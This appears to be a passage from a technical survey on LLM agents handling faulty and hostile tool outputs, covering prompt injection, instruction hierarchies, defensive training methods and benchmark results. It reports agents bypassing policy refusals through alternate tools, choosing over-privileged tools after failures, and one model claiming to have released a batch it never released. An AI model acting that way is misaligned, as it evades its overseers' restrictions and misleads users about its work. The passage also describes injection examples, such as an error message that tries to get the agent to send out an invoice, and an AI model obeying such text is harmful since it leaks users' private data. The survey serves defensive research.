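In Kraishan's tests, models treated 58.8% of silently wrong outputs as a problem, and did the same in 26.8% of runs without an injected fault. At these rates, if 1% of 10,000 outputs were wrong, the models would flag about 59 of the 100 wrong ones and 2,653 of the 9,900 correct ones, so only about 2% of the flags would be right.

The true share may be somewhat higher, because the 26.8% includes some reactions to genuine errors that Kraishan's tasks produce, such as failed logins and insufficient balances. The figure excludes runs where the call under review failed, but a model may still have been responding to an earlier error.

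The learned rules flag far fewer correct outputs. In an audit on the harder ToolMaze tasks, they caught 79.6% of silent faults and flagged 1.39% of correct outputs.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Flags that are right: models in Kraishan's tests | Flags that are right: learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 1% | 2% | 37% |
| 10% | 20% | 86% |

The columns come from different tasks and faults, so comparing them doesn't show which method is better. Using the 46% detection rate from the incident-based test lowers the middle figure for the rules from 37% to 25%.

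If every flag leads to one extra call, acting on the models' flags takes about 46 calls for each wrong output they catch. Checking every output against a second source would take 100 calls for each wrong output, but would catch more of them. At these rates, it makes sense to run rules that take little compute on every output and save the second source for important ones, such as a rate that determines a payment.

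False flags can do harm beyond the extra calls. In Panthi and Abdelfattah's test, when the tools were working, notes from the learned rules turned five failures into successes and five successes into failures.

The same arithmetic applies to training with injected faults. In the Bench2Robust environment from the previous section, 14% of calls returned silently wrong data and 26% returned an explicit error, so about 19% of the outputs that looked normal were wrong. At Kraishan's rates, 34% of a model's flags would be right in that environment, but only 2% would be right in a deployment where 1% of outputs are wrong. A model trained at that fault rate could learn to doubt its tools far more often than it should.

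## Tool outputs that contain hostile instructions

Unlike the accidental faults in earlier sections, prompt injection is deliberate. An attacker puts text in a web page, an email, a product review or another place where a tool will pick it up, to make the model do something the user never asked for. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or the user's account. The tool works correctly and returns the text, which enters the model's context like any other output.

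Ignoring every instruction in a tool output would make a model hard to redirect but bad at recovering from errors. For example, if an exchange-rate tool returns a notice that the parameter "to" is now "target", the model has to follow that instruction to get the rate. Such guidance is common. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) counts 3,001 error messages in 150 widely used Model Context Protocol servers, and 949 (32%) include a next step.

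### What an output may change

The model may use a tool output to decide how to do the user's task, but the output may not change the task or grant new permissions. This rule resolves most of this conflict. The table applies it to three error messages from the rate tool, any of which an honest company might send.

| Content of the error message | Effect of following it | Right response |
|---|---|---|
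| The parameter "to" is now "target" | The same request goes to the same service in a new form | Send the corrected request |
| The free allowance has run out, and a paid plan would restore access | The user spends money | Try another free service or ask the user |
| The service needs a copy of the invoice before it returns a rate | Private data goes to an outside company | Keep the invoice private, try another service and tell the user |

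Under this rule, the model doesn't have to guess whether a message's author is honest. A company might have a good reason to want the invoice, but the user asked only for a conversion, so the user should decide.

The right response also depends on what the user has already allowed. If the user said the model could spend up to $10 on rates, a $5 plan is part of the task. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that the wording of an instruction can't show whether it is legitimate, because that depends on what the user delegated. In one of its tests, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 filter had to distinguish two versions of an email that differed in a single clause. It scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

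The rule doesn't protect against an attacker who supplies a wrong exchange rate, because a wrong rate doesn't change the task or the model's permissions. The model needs the checks described in the previous section to catch the error.

### How developers train the defence

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) introduced a ranking of instruction sources, with the system message first, then the user, then tool outputs. OpenAI later added the application developer between the system message and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking as a procedure that starts with all possible responses and goes through the sources from highest to lowest. At each source, it keeps only the responses that satisfy that source's instructions, unless none would remain, in which case it ignores the conflicting instructions.

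This procedure lets the model use the renamed parameter because doing so doesn't conflict with anything the user said. But taken literally, the procedure would also let a tool output add an action, such as sending the invoice to a stranger, because the model can do that and still convert the 1,250 dollars. The ranking therefore also needs a rule that tool outputs can't add tasks.

The ranking also affects how to apply the earlier finding by Woo and colleagues that models recover more often when an error appears in the user's message. If the surrounding software copies the tool's text into that message, the text gains the user's authority, so the software should write the error note itself.

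Preference pairs are another method. *SecAlign* (2024) takes an ordinary instruction with some data and inserts an unrelated instruction into the data. The preferred response completes the user's instruction, and the rejected one follows the inserted text. A program can build these pairs automatically, without human labels. Training then minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(preferred) ÷ p₀(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) ÷ p₀(rejected))])

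where p is a response's probability under the model in training, p₀ is its probability under the original model, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms. Suppose the probability of the preferred response falls from 50% to 40% and that of the rejected one falls from 40% to 10%. The expression in square brackets rises from 0 to about 1.16 and the loss falls, although the model has become less likely to give the preferred response. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason such training can change a model's behaviour even when there is no attack.

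Reinforcement learning can use attacks that adapt to the model as it learns. In *IH-Challenge*, an attacker model writes a message, tests it on the current version of the defender, which is the model being trained, and revises it within a fixed number of attempts. A short program scores the defender's responses. Some tasks are harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as failure. Without those tasks, the average score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.95 to 0.83.

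Other projects also include harmless material. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains on both compatible and conflicting instructions. *CoER* (2026) trains the attacker along with the defender, and gives the defender some tasks without attacks. *CoDeL* (2026) mixes attacked and clean contexts, and its prompt instructs the defender to use relevant tool results but not to perform actions the user didn't request.

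Dhouib and colleagues included honest guidance in their training data. A frozen copy of the model writes small tool-use tasks, many of which it can complete only by following a tool output, such as an error that names the correct record. It solves each task and then writes hostile text to insert into the outputs. A second copy, the student, reads each trace with or without the hostile text and learns to match the token probabilities the frozen copy produced on the clean trace. The student therefore learns to continue as if the hostile text weren't there, while still acting on the honest guidance.

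### Attack success and ordinary usefulness

Dhouib and colleagues tested Google's Gemma-4-12B on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDojo has 97 tasks in office work, banking, travel and messaging, and only six require the model to change its plan along the way. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks that all require this, and each includes at least one legitimate instruction from a third party that the model has to follow. The task columns show results without attacks.

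| Training | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: successful attacks | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| Fine-tuning on function-calling traces | 73.2% | 0.5% | 17.5% | 1.5% |
| SecAlign++, a newer version of SecAlign | 77.3% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

All three methods stopped nearly all of these attacks, but they differ greatly in how much they lower task scores. SecAlign++ lowered the score by 7 points on AgentDojo and 16 on AgentDyn, as one would expect if it had made the model less likely to follow guidance. But AgentDyn tasks are about twice as long, which may explain some of the difference. On Qwen3.8-27B, however, SecAlign++ left the AgentDojo score unchanged and raised the AgentDyn score by 3 points.

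Filters outside the model can be even more disruptive. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o completed 53% of AgentDyn tasks without a defence and none with a ProtectAI filter, which couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones. Meta SecAlign, a defended version of Llama 3.3 70B, completed 55% of tasks and let 9% of attacks succeed. The undefended Llama completed only 10% of tasks, so the additional training must have improved the model's ability to complete tasks as well as its security.

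OpenAI's results for GPT-5-Mini show a smaller downside. Training on *IH-Challenge* reduced the success rate of human attackers, who could keep refining their attempts, from 36.2% to 11.7%. Adding a second model to check the responses reduced it to 7.1%. Judges preferred the model's chat responses to those of an older model 71% of the time before the training and 66% after. The human attackers worked on the dataset's own simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, not on long tasks with tools.

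Newer commercial models do well on fixed tests. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5, and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In June 2026, Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as the best model so far on that benchmark.

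### Whether defensive training harms recovery

Dhouib and colleagues come closest to testing this directly. They ran defended and undefended models on 11 attack-free tasks that required acting on guidance from a tool. The undefended models and the RAISED models completed all 11. The fine-tuned models completed none, and SecAlign++ left six unfinished: four of seven on Gemma and two of four on Nemotron, an Nvidia model.

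Several of these tasks require the model to recover from genuine errors. In one, the user wants to release a batch, and the error message names the correct record. The fine-tuned Gemma model reported that it had released the batch but released nothing. In another, the error message gives the correct location for publishing a menu, but the SecAlign++ version of Nemotron published it to the original location. On two tasks where the tool output recommended retrying with an updated setting, SecAlign++ retried successfully, while the fine-tuned models told the user to retry.

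Defensive training can therefore damage recovery, but these tasks don't show how often it does. Dhouib and colleagues chose them to illustrate the problem, and included only tasks on which at least one defended model failed.

A broader comparison gives weaker evidence. When the generated tasks were no longer steered towards honest guidance, Gemma's score fell from 83.5% to 80.8% on AgentDojo and from 60.0% to 56.7% on AgentDyn. The drop on AgentDyn is only about two tasks, and repeated training runs differed by about that much.

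*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) reports much larger losses in older, smaller models. SecAlign training lowered completion from 86.6% to 63.9% for Llama-3-8B and from 50.5% to 1.0% for Mistral-7B, as the models repeated failed steps until they ran out of turns. The defended Llama model refused in 47% of its first responses, before it had seen any tool output. This suggests that training damaged its ability to use tools at all, rather than its willingness to follow guidance. Completion and timeout rates add up to 100% for every model, so "completed" may only mean that the model stopped before the turn limit.

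### Whether recovery training makes models easier to redirect

No published study seems to have compared how easily attackers can redirect the same model before and after recovery training. Dhouib and colleagues report mildly reassuring results. When they kept the method constant but replaced ordinary function-calling traces with their own, which are rich in honest guidance, the attack success rate changed from 1.1% to 1.0% on AgentDojo and from 2.1% to 1.6% on AgentDyn. But every attacked trace in that training also trained the model to resist injections, which the recovery methods in earlier sections, such as PALADIN and Fission-GRPO, weren't designed to do.

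Models sometimes work around a policy even without an attacker. In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) studied what models do when the surrounding software refuses an action that breaks a policy. Without further guidance, nine models found another way to carry out the forbidden action in 3% to 30% of runs. When honest recovery advice appeared next to the refusal, seven of them did so in 46% to 100% of runs.

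The other two, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek Flash, mostly respected the refusal, going against it in only 17% and 3% of cases. But they recovered from only 62% and 43% of ordinary faults that came with the same advice, compared with 84% to 99% for the other seven, so no model was good at both. Nine models are too few to show that recovery training causes this tradeoff, but training a model to follow advice more readily could plausibly make it worse at respecting refusals.

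Lian and colleagues also point out a problem with the Bench2Robust environment described earlier. It treats switching to another tool as the correct recovery when authorization fails. That is right if the login system is broken, but wrong if someone decided that the model shouldn't have access. A model trained this way may learn to work around deliberate restrictions as well as broken logins.

Tool failures also make models more likely to choose more powerful tools. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), Qwen3-8B used a riskier tool than it needed in 8.1% of scenarios when no tools failed and in 56.6% when tools failed.

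### Random faults and adaptive attackers

A test with random faults measures average performance. Timeouts don't become more frequent when a model handles them badly, so a model that fails on one fault in a hundred loses about 1% of its tasks. An attacker can search for an input that makes the model fail and use it every time.

Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model used a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. If attempts were independent and each had a 17.8% chance of success,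 the chance of at least one success would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt, so some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others.

The low attack success rates for RAISED come from fixed attacks that weren't designed against it. Dhouib and colleagues also tried an attacker that learns from the model's responses, but in most cases it never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. They rightly don't count this as evidence of security. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacker against their finished model, its success rate started low and kept climbing. Adding a second model to check the responses slowed the increase.

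### Limits that don't depend on the model

Because training can't guarantee that a model will resist, the surrounding software has to limit what a redirected model can do. For an agent that converts invoices, it should enforce at least these limits:

- The agent has only the permissions its task needs. It can read rates and invoices but can't send files to outside addresses.
- Payments, disclosures of private data and changes to permissions need the user's approval, through a channel that tool outputs can't write to.
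- A refusal applies to the result, not just to one tool. If the agent may not share an invoice, it may not do so by email, by upload or by copying the file.
- A replacement tool has to pass the same checks as the original. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that should scan a report before uploading it. If the scanner fails, the agent might use another scanner, or it might upload the report unscanned. Both complete the task, but only one keeps the protection.

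Such limits don't have to interfere with recovery. Lian and colleagues tested how four models responded when high-risk actions were refused and the refusals included recovery advice. The models bypassed 63% of the refusals. Removing the advice from refusals but leaving it on ordinary faults lowered this to 18%. When the software also remembered each forbidden result and blocked every route to it, the figure fell to zero, while recovery from ordinary faults was 82%, compared with 83% without any defence. The zero follows from the design, but only if the software recognizes the forbidden result, which is harder in a real system than in a test with one known alternative.

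A second language model that reviewed each call did much worse. It cut the high-risk figure to 7%, but recovery fell to 9% because it blocked almost as many calls after genuine faults as after refusals.

Limits on the agent's plan can also be too strict. CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a fixed program before any tool runs, blocked every attack in AgentDyn but completed none of the tasks, because each task depended on something the agent could learn only while doing it.
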